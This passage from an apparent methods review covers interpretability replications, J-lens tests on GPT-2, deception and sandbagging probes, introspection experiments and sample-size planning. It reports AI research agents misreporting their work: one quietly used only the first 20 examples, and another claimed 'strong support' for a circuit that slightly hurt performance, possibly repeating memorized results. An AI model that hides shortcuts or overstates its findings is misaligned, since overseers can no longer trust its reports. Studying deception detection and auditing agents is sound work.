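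Huang and Wang gave image, text and formatting tokens equal total weight when averaging over positions. Image tokens often greatly outnumber text tokens, so a plain average would mostly reflect the image tokens. They also varied the amount of data, fitting lenses for Qwen3-VL-8B on 1, 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 prompts and drawing a heatmap for each. This is the right kind of check for the block structure, although it varies only the amount of text and not the kind.

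Their interventions suggest that one vector per concept may be too few. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B a Canadian flag and swapped the vectors for "Canada" and "Australia", as in the original experiments. The model then identified the country as Australia but still gave its capital as Ottawa. When they used 25 vectors per country and a different way of replacing them, the model gave the capital as Canberra.

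Nobody appears to have published the count of active vectors or the share of activation variance for an open model. Gurnee and colleagues have released code for fitting the lens, so it should be possible to measure both.

### The failure on GPT-2

An informal replication on GPT-2 small compared the J-lens with the logit lens at 11 layers. The experimenter fitted the J-lens on 30 sequences and checked how highly each lens ranked the model's most likely next token on 60 other prompts. The logit lens did better at every layer. It gave that token a median rank between 1 and 43, while the J-lens gave it median ranks in the thousands in early layers and between about 5 and 38 in the last two.

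The logit lens also won at 22 of 23 layers in GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters compared with GPT-2 small's 124 million. The experimenter counted the remaining layer as a win for the J-lens, but the reported ranks were effectively tied, at 221 for the J-lens and 220 for the logit lens.

Two checks suggest the code was sound. The J-lens gave exactly the same results as the logit lens when the identity matrix replaced **J**ₗ, and the computed derivatives matched the effect of small changes to the real network.

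The experimenter then tried several changes:

| Change | Result on GPT-2 small |
| --- | --- |
| Fit on 150 sequences instead of 30 | J-lens still lost at all 11 layers |
| Correct for how common each token is | J-lens still lost at all 11 layers |
| Keep only the largest 1% of the entries in **J**ₗ | J-lens won at 7 of 11 layers |
| Skip the first 16 positions when fitting | Typical early-layer rank improved from 8,320 to 1,937, but J-lens still lost at all 11 |
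| Skip the first 32 positions | Rank improved to 408, but J-lens still lost at all 11 |

The predicted tokens showed that the wins at seven layers were false. Across all 60 prompts, only nine different tokens came first in the readout, and the top five contained only filler such as commas and spaces. Common tokens like these are often the right answer, so a lens can get a good median rank by favouring them whatever the prompt. The surviving entries traced back to two of GPT-2's known outlier dimensions.

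### Why it failed

Too little text is unlikely to explain the J-lens's poor ranks in early layers. Random error should shrink by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, when the number of sequences rises from 30 to 150, but those ranks stayed in the thousands. Ten prompts were enough for a useful lens on Sonnet 4.5. GPT-2 could in principle need more than 150 sequences, but these results give no evidence that it does.

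The main test also measured next-token prediction, which the J-lens does badly by design. Gurnee and colleagues report that its accuracy at predicting the next token is near zero through most of the early layers of their own models. It matched the model's next-token predictions worst of the three lenses they compared, and did worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. They consider this an advantage, because they want the lens to show intermediate concepts instead of the coming output. The J-lens doing worse than the logit lens on this test therefore agrees with the original results. The logit lens is also hard to beat on GPT-2, where *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* describes it as working reasonably well.

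The metric doesn't explain everything, though. In the last few layers of Claude, all three lenses converge on the same prediction, but in GPT-2 the J-lens was still behind near the end. It also did badly at predicting the next five tokens, where one might expect it to do well. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, its error was 8 to 9 nats higher than the logit lens's. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gives an error of only 10.8 nats, so the J-lens could have beaten uniform guessing only if the logit lens's error was below 3 nats. That is lower than GPT-2 small usually achieves even for the next token. The J-lens was therefore almost certainly worse than uniform guessing, so it must have assigned high probability to wrong tokens.

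Something was probably distorting the average, most likely the positions at the start of each text. Leaving out 32 of them improved the early-layer rank twentyfold, far more than the extra text did. GPT-2 has a massive activation at the first position, which early layers create by greatly amplifying certain directions. A small change there could have an enormous effect on the outlier dimensions, and that effect could dominate the average Jacobian. More sequences wouldn't help, since each one adds another first position.

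This can't be the whole explanation, because skipping 16 positions already removes the first token, yet skipping 32 improved the rank almost fivefold again. The rank was still improving at the highest value tested, so skipping more might help. On Sonnet 4.5, leaving out the first several tokens made no meaningful difference, so the best setting seems to depend on the model.

Model size may also contribute. Murphy and Brostow found that the late-layer J-lens vectors of different models become more alike as models grow, with most of the increase below about one billion parameters. Debiased CKA rose by 0.052 for each tenfold increase in size (95% interval 0.022 to 0.087). Both GPT-2 models are below one billion parameters, but agreement between models is only indirect evidence of how well the lens works in any one of them. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether small models have a comparable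 workspace.

The results from GPT-2 medium are inconclusive. Its error gap for future tokens was 5.0 to 7.3 nats, smaller than in GPT-2 small, but it grew with distance, while the gap in GPT-2 small stayed flat.

The GPT-2 experiments didn't measure CKA between layers, the number of active vectors or the share of variance, so they neither support nor contradict the three structural numbers. A fairer test would use questions that GPT-2 can answer and that require a known unstated word, then check which lens finds that word. Running it on the two larger GPT-2 models, with 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and skipping the same positions in each, would help separate the effect of model size from that of the first tokens.

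## Which other findings failed to replicate, and was sample size the cause?

The J-lens failed on GPT-2 mainly because of the metric and the first positions of each text. Among four other cases, sampling error is enough to explain the change in a circuit's score and the spread in a deception detector's early scores, but not the detector's failure on a different kind of text. The results on SAE features and introspection depend more on what the researchers compared and where in the model they looked.

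### A circuit score from the first 20 examples

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that checks interpretability research by rerunning its code. In one test, it checked the work of another AI system, which they had asked to find the circuit that GPT-2 uses to turn "Chief Executive Officer" into "CEO". That system reported a score of 0.66 for how well the circuit's outputs correlate with the full model's. The checker found an overlapping circuit but a score of 0.72. The checker used the full dataset, while the first system had used only the first 20 examples and had not reported this.

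A gap this large is unsurprising with 20 examples. If the score is a correlation across examples and the true value is 0.72, 95% of random samples of 20 will give a score between about 0.41 and 0.88. Readers couldn't have known the score was this imprecise, because the report didn't mention the subset. The first 20 examples also may not be a random sample, since many datasets are sorted. The checker found the same gap in three runs, but these aren't independent confirmations, because each run used the same full dataset.

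Bai and colleagues applied the checker to 30 pieces of research: ten AI replications of published results, ten AI answers to open questions and ten repositories by human researchers. Over 90% failed at least one reproducibility check. The share with wrong results could be lower, because the checks also cover crashes, missing packages and duplicated code, and one failure in three runs was enough to fail a check. Among the human-written repositories, one lacked the code for two experiments in its paper and another contained a notebook that wouldn't open. Human experts with the same checklist found 87 problems. The checker found 67 of these and 51 that the experts had missed, including the 20 examples.

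### Seventeen honest dialogues

Apollo Research trained probing classifiers to distinguish honest from deceptive responses by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and reported AUROC values of 0.96 to 0.999. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random deceptive response higher than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An informal follow-up reproduced Apollo's nine published values exactly from Apollo's released scores, then trained similar classifiers on five smaller models.

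For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the experimenter first used a single split of 84 honest and 203 deceptive role-playing dialogues into training and validation sets. The AUROC ranged from 0.88 to 0.97 depending on the random seed. The validation set contained only about 17 honest dialogues, so moving one from the bottom of the ranking to the top would lower the AUROC by 1/17, or 0.06. With 17 honest and 41 deceptive dialogues and a true AUROC of about 0.94, a standard approximation gives a standard error of 0.03, so chance alone would produce a spread like the one observed.

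The experimenter then switched to five-fold cross-validation, which tests every dialogue once, using a classifier trained on the other four-fifths of the data. This gave 0.9365, just below the minimum of 0.94 the experimenter had set in advance. Even with all 84 honest dialogues, the standard error is about 0.014, four times the shortfall, so the data can't show whether the classifier's true score is below the minimum.

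Another result of the follow-up can't be due to sampling error. When the experimenter trained classifiers on the role-playing dialogues and tested them on sandbagging, where a model deliberately answers badly, the AUROC was between 0.157 and 0.273 for all five models. Even the highest value is 14 standard errors below 0.5, so the classifiers reliably ranked the responses the wrong way round. The role-playing dialogues are free-form and the sandbagging ones are multiple-choice, so the classifiers may have learned something about format instead of deception, which more role-playing dialogues wouldn't fix. None of this contradicts Apollo's results, because the follow-up didn't test the 70-billion-parameter model and only ran smaller models on responses it had written.

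### SAE probes against better baselines

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether probing classifiers work better on SAE features than on raw activations in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They had concluded in an early informal write-up, covering about 60 datasets, that SAE features were a useful addition. Classifiers using SAE features beat the best baseline in 27% of comparisons, and in 35% with fewer than 34 training examples. These classifiers also seemed less affected by wrong labels. In the full paper, which covers 113 datasets, the researchers concluded the opposite.

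A method that wins 27% of comparisons is useful only if researchers can predict when it will win. The paper simulates a researcher who picks whichever classifier scores best on validation data, first from the baselines alone and then from the baselines plus the SAE classifiers. With plenty of balanced data, the researcher would have picked an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding the SAE classifiers would have slightly lowered the average test score. Adding them didn't help on average with scarce data or unbalanced classes either. Validation scores are unreliable when labels are wrong, so for that case the paper compared SAE classifiers directly with logistic regression, and again found no average benefit.

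Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE classifiers, based on one dataset. Its classifiers used each feature's maximum over all tokens in a text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this too, and the result depended on what they compared it with:

| SAE classifier uses | Baseline uses | SAE classifier wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
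| Either, chosen on validation data | Last token or a learned weighting of all tokens, chosen on validation data | 8.7% |

The SAE classifiers had gained much of their advantage in the second row from seeing more tokens. Once the baseline could also use the whole text, their win rate dropped by more than half. However, only five wins separate the last two rows, because the percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets (the paper reports using 60). The evidence that SAE classifiers rarely win is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how much the better baseline mattered.

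A single dataset is also a very small sample of datasets. Going by the figure in the second row, the SAE classifier would do better on about one in five datasets, and Anthropic's may have been one of them. Kantamneni and colleagues couldn't check because they didn't have access to it.

Their own case studies changed in the same way. One SAE feature led them to notice that many sentences in CoLA, a standard grammar dataset, seemed mislabeled. Another led them to a flaw in a dataset of human and AI-written text, where the AI texts more often end in a full stop. They later found that ordinary logistic regression could reveal both problems. The single SAE feature was still more accurate than logistic regression on the CoLA sentences that seemed mislabeled.

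### No hits in 400 trials

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models can notice changes to their own activations. He recorded the activations for a concept, subtracted those for a control prompt, and added the resulting vector to the residual stream. He then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength, and Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable.

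An informal replication on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had no successes in 400 trials. The experimenter injected two concepts ("love" and "all caps") at five strengths, with two versions of the prompt and 20 repetitions of each combination. For a trial to count as a success, the model had to notice the injection, name the concept, do both before its own text could reveal the concept, and stay coherent. There were also no false alarms in 80 trials without an injection.

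If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of no successes in 400 independent trials is (1 − *p*)⁴⁰⁰. This equals 5% when *p* is 0.75%, which is the one-sided 95% upper bound. The usual two-sided interval uses 2.5% and gives an upper limit of 0.92%. If the true rate had been 20%, the chance of no successes would have been about 10⁻³⁹, so 400 trials were enough to rule out a rate like Claude's under these conditions.

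But the experimenter tested only two concepts. If a model could always name a fifth of all concepts and never the rest, there would be a 64% chance (0.8²) that it could name neither of two randomly chosen concepts, however many trials were run on each. The experimenter's concepts weren't random, since both had worked on Claude, but they may be hard for Llama.

The experimenter tentatively concluded that the ability comes from Anthropic's particular training. A much larger study of the same Llama model, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026), makes this less likely. It tested 821 concepts at eight layers and four injection strengths. Among coherent responses, Llama detected the injection in 4.3% to 31.7% of cases, depending on the layer, and named the concept in 0.7% to 12.9%. It gave no false alarms in 50 control trials.

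Llama did best at layer 30 of 126, about a quarter of the way through the model. The failed replication used layer 84 in its main test and also tried layers 70, 90 and 100. Layer 84 is about two-thirds of the way through, where Lindsey had found Claude most sensitive. At layer 80, Lederman and Mahowald's rate for naming the concept was 0.7%. At that rate, 400 trials would produce 2.8 successes on average and none 6% of the time, even without the stricter conditions. The two studies' results for the later layers therefore hardly conflict. The null result most likely occurred because the experimenter used a layer that suits Claude but not Llama, with the narrow choice of concepts and the strict scoring contributing.

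Llama might still fail Lindsey's test at layer 30. Lederman and Mahowald didn't require it to answer before its own text could reveal the concept, and their injection continued while the model wrote, which pushes it towards the right word. When they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt in Qwen3-235B, the other model they studied, it named the concept far less often. Wrong guesses also had little to do with the injected concept, and in Qwen 75% of them were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models notice that something is unusual without reliably knowing what it is. Some of the "yes" answers may not reflect even this noticing. In 29% of trials at one injection strength at layer 30, Qwen also said that it felt as though it had hands.

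Other studies obtained higher detection rates by changing the measurement or the model. *Latent Introspection* (2026) measured the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers instead of counting the answers it gives. It found signs of detection in Qwen-32B and Llama-70B, and argues that counting answers can substantially underestimate the ability. Giving the model a document about introspection helped Qwen, but Llama-70B's accuracy was 37.9% with such a document and 75.2% without any background information. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which extra training raised detection to 95.5%. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that such training shows what researchers can teach a model, which may differ from what it could do before.

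### Sorting the causes

| Result | Likeliest cause | Would more data of the same kind help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Circuit score of 0.66, then 0.72 | Undisclosed subset | Yes |
| Deception classifier from 0.88 to 0.97 | Sampling error | Yes |
| Deception classifier below 0.3 on sandbagging | Different kind of text | No |
| SAE classifiers lose their advantage | Weak baseline | No, but more datasets would |
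| No introspection in Llama | Layer chosen for a different model | No, but more layers and concepts would |
| J-lens worse than the logit lens on GPT-2 | Different metric and distortion from early positions | No |

These studies often had a large sample of one thing but too small a sample of another. The introspection test had 400 trials but only two concepts, and Anthropic's SAE result may have used many texts, but they came from one dataset. The instability of circuits under resampling comes partly from the sample and partly from different wordings of the task.

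Sometimes the original paper reports too little for anyone to identify why a replication failed. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) partially replicates evidence that a language model chooses a rhyme before it writes the line. On open models, the main curve had the same shape as in the original, but the features for the planned word didn't appear at the line break, where the original study had found them. The original study gave no steering strengths or baseline probabilities, so the replicators had to work out the settings themselves. The models may also have been too small, and the paper recommends tests on models with more than 2.6 billion parameters. It also warns that a steering experiment can appear to succeed just because the injected word shows up in the output.

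### Has anyone counted the failures?

In work close to a survey of replications, Joshi and colleagues coded 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, mainly to compare each claim's wording with its evidence. Their scale has three levels: association, the effect of an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. For instance, a probing classifier provides evidence of an association, but they place the claim that a model "encodes" a concept at the highest level.

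Of the 185 claims they could score, 99 (53.5%) used stronger language than the method supports. The share fell to 47.0% when they stopped counting claims whose only fault was a conventional phrase such as "the circuit". They also searched citations, GitHub issues, forum posts and authors' retrospectives, and coded each finding as replicated, partly replicated, not replicated or without evidence. They give no totals for these codes, and their analysis script has the replication tables commented out, so the study provides no replication rate. Even with totals, a rate would cover only findings that someone had tried to replicate, and these are probably not typical.

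The figures on wording are uncertain too. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, coded the claims under human oversight. When the researchers had 43 of the claims checked against the original papers, 16% needed corrections, mostly about where in the paper a claim appeared. Seven language models then coded all the claims independently. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.66 for the strength of the method and 0.56 for the strength of the claim, which was below the researchers' target of 0.6. When Claude Opus 4.5 repeated the coding with a fixed prompt, the share of overly strong claims fell from 53.5% to 41.9%.

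That 11.6-point difference is larger than the standard error, which is 3.7 points if all claims are independent and about 7 if every claim in a paper gets the same code. The 50 papers also weren't a random sample of the field.

Joshi and colleagues warn against reading the result as a sign that findings are untrustworthy. One of the papers they used to calibrate the coding claims very strongly to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm, and several groups have replicated its findings. Whether a paper words its claims too strongly is a separate question from whether its findings replicate.

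### When the replicator already knows the answer

AI systems could greatly reduce the work of replication, but the original paper may be in their training data. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an AI system based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits and asked it to work out what each component does. The system could run its own experiments, and GPT-5 then compared its explanations with the published ones. The system seemed competitive with human researchers.

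The researchers then asked Claude what it knew about the circuit for indirect object identification, without letting it run any experiments. It listed the attention heads by layer and number and described their roles. Its earlier work hadn't made this knowledge obvious, since it hadn't mentioned recognising the task, most of its explanations avoided the original paper's terms, and its answers weren't perfect.

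For other circuits, it could often guess a plausible mechanism from the task alone, because there are few possibilities. One of the six circuits has only two groups of components, so matching explanations to groups at random would be right about half the time.

To test how much the system relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results for the memorized circuit with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy fell substantially when shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so the system used the experiments. Below that level, accuracy hardly changed. The system either filled the gaps from memory or could still detect the real pattern through the noise, and the test can't show which.

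A successful replication is weaker evidence when the replicating system may be repeating the published answer from memory. Suppose a published finding has a 50% chance of being true, and an independent replication confirms 80% of true findings and 20% of false ones. A confirmation then raises the probability that the finding is true to 80%. If the system instead repeats the published answer half the time and replicates independently the other half, it will confirm 90% of true findings and 60% of false ones, and a confirmation raises the probability to only 60%. A larger probe set wouldn't help with the half of the answers that don't depend on the data.

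One of the AI replications that Bai and colleagues checked, of the same circuit for indirect object identification, may be an example. The AI system wrote that its result "strongly supports" the published hypothesis. But the circuit it found retained −4.2% of the model's performance, so it pushed slightly towards the wrong answer. Bai and colleagues suspect that the system may have been repeating what it remembered from its training data.

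*Mechanist* (2026) tested AI systems on 16 recent interpretability papers, giving them each paper's claim but not the paper or its code. This prevents copying during the test, and recent papers are less likely to be in the training data, but a system could still recall a paper or guess its result from the claim.

Agreement with a published explanation is also a poor standard when that explanation is wrong. An earlier paper described one attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. The system's experiments didn't consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked 150 texts from the Pile. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. A system that had memorized the published label would have scored better than one that relied on its experiments.

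One proposed test of an explanation doesn't need a published answer to compare it with. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output, so a good explanation should group interchangeable heads together. In four of the five circuits tested, groupings that did better on this test also tended to agree more with the published ones. In the fifth, there was almost no relationship.

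## How many texts are enough?

A few hundred documents can be plenty for measuring one quantity and far too few for another, even in the same model. The number needed depends on the quantity, how precise the estimate must be, and which population of texts it should describe. For most kinds of claim, researchers can roughly estimate the sample size before running the full experiment.

### Averages and differences

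L0 and the share of active neurons are averages, so the usual formula for a mean works if each document counts as one observation. Compute the average within each document, then the standard deviation *s* of these averages across documents. A 95% interval of ±*h* needs

*n* = (1.96 × *s*/*h*)²

documents. Suppose the share of active neurons has a standard deviation of 0.08 between documents. An interval of ±0.01 then needs 246 documents, ±0.02 needs 62, and ±0.005 needs 984. At 512 tokens per document, 246 documents are about 126,000 tokens, which takes little computing time. It is best to cut all documents to the same length, because otherwise an average over documents differs from an average over tokens.

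Many claims compare two models or two layers. For these, researchers use a power analysis, which finds the sample size that gives a good chance (the power, usually 80%) of detecting a difference of a given size. Miller gives a version for two models that answer the same questions. In its simplest form, it is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / δ²

where *s* is now the standard deviation of the differences between paired scores, and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 1.96 limits false positives to 5%, and the 0.84 gives a power of 80%. In Miller's example, detecting a difference of three percentage points takes about 969 questions.

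The same formula applies to activations. If two versions of a model each have a standard deviation of 0.08 between documents, detecting a difference of 0.01 in their shares of active neurons takes:

| Design | Documents needed |
| --- | --- |
| Different documents for each version | 1,005 per version |
| Same documents, correlation of 0.5 between the two versions | 503 |
| Same documents, correlation of 0.9 | 101 |

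Using the same documents for both versions therefore saves a lot of text.

These formulas rely on the average being roughly normally distributed, which can fail in small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. Ordinary bootstrap intervals were also too narrow. For yes-or-no data, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one.

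### Features that rarely fire

The usual interval fails if a feature never fires in the sample, because it gives a rate of zero with a margin of zero. The bound of about 3/*n* from the discussion of dead features is more useful. If a feature fires with probability *p*, the chance of no firings in *n* independent tokens is about e^(−*np*), which is 5% when *np* is 3. Showing that a feature fires on fewer than one token in a million therefore takes 3 million independent tokens without a firing. The rule also works for documents, so a feature that never fires in 300 documents probably fires in fewer than 1% of documents.

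This bound applies to a single feature chosen in advance. If a dictionary has 16,000 features that each fire on one token in a million, about 800 of them will still be silent after 3 million tokens. The expected number of silent features drops below one after about 9.7 million tokens.

Measuring a firing rate takes more text than putting a bound on it. With *k* independent firings, the relative standard error is about 1/√*k*, so a 95% interval of ±20% needs 96 firings. A feature that fires on one token in 10,000 needs about 960,000 independent tokens to produce that many. If the feature fires five times in every document where it appears, the sample needs 96 such documents, or about 4.8 million tokens.

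### Similarity scores

For ordinary CKA, the main cost is getting rid of the bias. If two unrelated layers both have a participation ratio of *P*, they score about *P*/(*n* + *P*), as derived earlier. Keeping that score below 0.05 takes 19 × *P* independent inputs, and keeping it below 0.01 takes 99 × *P*:

| Participation ratio | Inputs for a chance score below 0.05 | Below 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
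| 50 | 950 | 4,950 |
| 100 | 1,900 | 9,900 |
| 500 | 9,500 | 49,500 |
| 4,096 | about 78,000 | about 406,000 |

Debiased CKA avoids most of this problem. As a check, *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) shuffled 25,000 inputs and got debiased scores of at most 0.00054. The shuffling method of Gröger and colleagues closely matched debiased CKA at 1,024 inputs, and it also works for measures that have no debiased version.

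Debiasing doesn't remove the noise, however. In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists, so even the debiased version keeps a small bias. They also study a related distance that omits CKA's normalization and has an unbiased estimator. When researchers record every dimension, as they can in a language model, that estimator's standard error falls roughly as 1/√*n* for layers that clearly differ and faster, as 1/*n*, for nearly identical layers.

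If debiased CKA behaves similarly, it is easy to estimate from a first run how many documents it needs. If the score has a standard error of 0.02 with 500 documents, the interval is about ±0.04, and narrowing it to ±0.01 takes 16 times as many documents, or 8,000. Showing that two layers are more similar than chance usually takes far fewer, because the scores of unrelated layers vary little. The right way to test this is to shuffle the inputs, because the bootstrap is unreliable for unrelated layers.

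The number of inputs needed also depends on the measure. The rate that Xiong and colleagues derive doesn't get worse as the inputs become more complex. *Estimating shape distances on neural representations with limited samples* (Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) studies the Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of activations to fit another and measures the remaining gap. In its worst-case bound, by contrast, doubling the number of dimensions requires four times as many inputs for the same guarantee. Xiong and colleagues don't recommend their distance over CKA in general, because merely rescaling the activations changes it.

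### Stage counts and other structures

A stage count has no simple standard error, so the test described earlier measures its reliability by the share of random halves that give the same count. Halves are a good size because the average of a half-sample varies around the full-sample average by about as much as the full-sample average varies around the true value. If 83 of 100 random halves give four stages, the share is 83%, with a margin of about 7 points. Drawing more halves makes this percentage more precise but doesn't raise it. If the share stays near 60% as the number of documents doubles twice, the data probably don't favour one count.

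Drawing with replacement can also work if the analysis leaves out comparisons between an item and its own copy. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) do this in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, where they resample tables of distances between brain responses to different stimuli. In their simulations, the method estimates the variability well.

Resampling can test a count only if the rule could have returned a different one. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) finds three phases in eight models, but its procedure always looks for exactly two breakpoints, so every resample would give three phases and only the boundary positions could change. The paper reports that they move by one to three layers when one setting of the analysis changes. *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives an algorithm that finds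 the best way to cut a similarity heatmap into a chosen number of phases. To test a count with it, a researcher would need another rule for choosing the number, and would have to rerun both the rule and the algorithm on every resample.

Publishing all the counts is also better than publishing only their average. *Heterogeneous Ordinal Structure Learning with Bayesian Nonparametric Complexity Discovery* (2026) sorted 4,788 survey respondents into five groups and repeated the analysis on 20 bootstrap samples. The number of groups averaged 4.0, which could mean four groups every time, or three in half the samples and five in the other half. The paper does report that the weak point is the two smallest groups, which sometimes merge.

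Bootstrapping also works for directions in activation space. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trained probing classifiers for several moral concepts and refitted their directions on 200 bootstrap samples. In the middle and late layers, the refitted directions had an average cosine similarity above 0.8 with the originals. In the first six layers, the average was only 0.74 to 0.80. The concepts were most clearly separated at the first layer, where the directions were less stable, so the paper advises caution about that result.

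### What a pilot can tell you

All these calculations need an estimate of the variation, which usually comes from a small first study, or pilot. Zhu and colleagues proposed an early method of this kind in 2022 for comparing two probing classifiers. It has three steps:

1. Run both classifiers on a small dataset and note the difference *d* between their accuracies.
2. Use a bound from learning theory to find how many training examples would keep each accuracy within *d*/2 of the best achievable one, so that chance is unlikely to reverse the order.
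3. Check by simulation that a test set of matching size gives a power of at least 0.8.

In one case, they compared BERT with a copy they had damaged by training it on scrambled text. A pilot difference of 13 points led to a recommendation of about 22,000 training examples. The bound behind this figure depends on the number of possible classifiers, which the paper miscalculates by multiplying the 769 weights by the 2³² values each can take. The correct number is 2³² to the power of 769, which would raise the recommendation to almost 8 million. The published recommendations are therefore rules of thumb without a theoretical guarantee. The recommendation was still more than sufficient in this case, because 1,024 training and 256 test examples gave enough statistical power.

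The method is also very sensitive to the pilot, because the recommendation is proportional to 1/*d*². When Zhu and colleagues compared BERT with an older set of word vectors, the measured difference ranged from 0.9 to 4.9 points across pilots of different sizes, and the recommendations ranged from 158,000 to 4.6 million examples, although about 16,000 were enough. In another comparison, between two practically equal classifiers, the method recommended up to 7.8 million examples. Zhu and colleagues call such recommendations meaningless, since more data can't reveal a difference that doesn't exist. Miller's approach avoids this problem because the researcher decides in advance how small a difference would matter and uses the pilot only to estimate the variation.

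Even that estimate is rough. With 30 documents and roughly normal data, a measured standard deviation of 0.08 is compatible with true values from about 0.064 to 0.108. The first example could therefore need anywhere from 156 to 445 documents, rather than 246. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) sensibly recommends adding a margin to the pilot's estimate. For variance explained, a pilot can be badly misleading if it happens to contain no massive activations.

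*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tests how well pilots predict the loss of precision from using few independent sources. On GSM-Symbolic, a maths benchmark with many variants of each problem template, a score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, but 9.2 points when they came from ten templates. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was about 0.74, so going from five to ten variants per template would reduce the standard deviation by only 2%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories, the ICC was only about 0.04, and 40 tasks from two repositories gave a standard deviation just 1.25 times that of 40 random tasks. This matters for circuit research too, because researchers often generate thousands of prompts from a few templates.

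A pilot also needs enough sources. With six maths questions and their variants, the predicted increase in the standard deviation was between 38% too low and 20% too high in most trials. With 15 questions, it was between 11% too low and 16% too high, and Qiu recommends at least 15. Results from earlier models can replace a pilot if they come from the same benchmark. On SWE-bench, results from three earlier systems were enough to plan the test of a typical new one.

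Correcting the error bars afterwards is harder. When Qiu redrew whole templates from the ten in the sample, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time. *GYROval* (2026) cites a rule of thumb that such corrections need about 50 groups, and notes that tests with 11 to 20 groups give false positives 8% to 12% of the time instead of 5%. Widening the intervals using the ICC from the pilot worked much better for simple accuracy, but poorly for the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, which isn't a simple average of the attempts. CKA and the participation ratio aren't simple averages either, so the correction may not work for them.

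A study's power also depends on the claim it tests. A simulation in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) showed that about 20 fully rated concepts would be enough to detect the overall difference between automatic and human-written labels, though the paper notes that detecting this difference doesn't validate any particular concept's label. *evalci* (2026) describes software that calculates power and computes standard errors for grouped data.

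### Pilot, then double

For most measurements of activations, running more text is cheap, so it is easier to increase the sample step by step than to predict its size exactly:

1. Choose the population of texts, the formula and the required precision before looking at results.
2. Run a pilot on at least 30 documents, each from a different source if possible, and compute the number separately for each document if it is an average.
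3. Estimate the variation between documents and the sample size it implies.
4. Double the number of documents until the interval is narrow enough. Compare the result at each size with the previous one.
5. Repeat the procedure on a second domain.

The rule for when to stop adding documents has to depend on the width of the interval. If a researcher instead keeps adding documents until a difference becomes significant, the false positive rate rises well above 5%, because every new test is another opportunity to find a significant difference by chance.

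Comparing successive sizes reveals a bias that the error bars miss. When a sample doubles, an unbiased average should typically change by about one standard error of the larger sample. *Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs* (2026) measured CKA in Cambrian, a model that processes images and text, with 1,000 bootstrap samples at each of four sizes. These are the results for layer 15:

| Image–text pairs | CKA | Reported standard error |
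| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.384 | 0.0013 |
| 1,000 | 0.362 | 0.0011 |
| 2,000 | 0.349 | 0.0008 |
| 5,000 | 0.341 | 0.0004 |

The drop from 1,000 to 2,000 pairs is about 16 times the standard error, although the paper concludes that the values are stable. A narrow interval around 0.384 would exclude all the later values. The pattern fits the bias of ordinary CKA, which roughly halves each time the sample doubles. If that bias explains the drops, the bias left after a doubling is about as large as the last drop, so the score should settle near 0.349 − 0.013 = 0.336. The true value is probably slightly lower, because drawing pairs with replacement adds some bias at every size.

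Doubling a sample can also confirm that the original was large enough. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) increased its sample from 50 to 100 prompt pairs and compared the results in 119 combinations of experiment, model and setting. The conclusions stayed the same and the intervals became narrower. Researchers who already have a large pool of prompts can test smaller subsets instead. *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy* (2026) drew subsets of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 prompts, 500 times each, to find the smallest number that gives stable estimates.

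### Why a second domain is necessary

If a model's L0 is 50 on news and 65 on code, a million news articles will give a narrow interval around 50 and no evidence of the 65. In an extreme case from Qiu's results, all 40 programming tasks came from one repository. Redrawing repositories gave intervals that never contained the score for the full benchmark, because there was only one repository to redraw.

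Even the number of stages found in a model can depend on the domain. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) places the first boundary in Llama-3 at layer 2 for nearly all the tasks and languages it tested. The position of a later boundary, which begins a stage where the activations hardly change, depends on the task. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had no such stage for some datasets.

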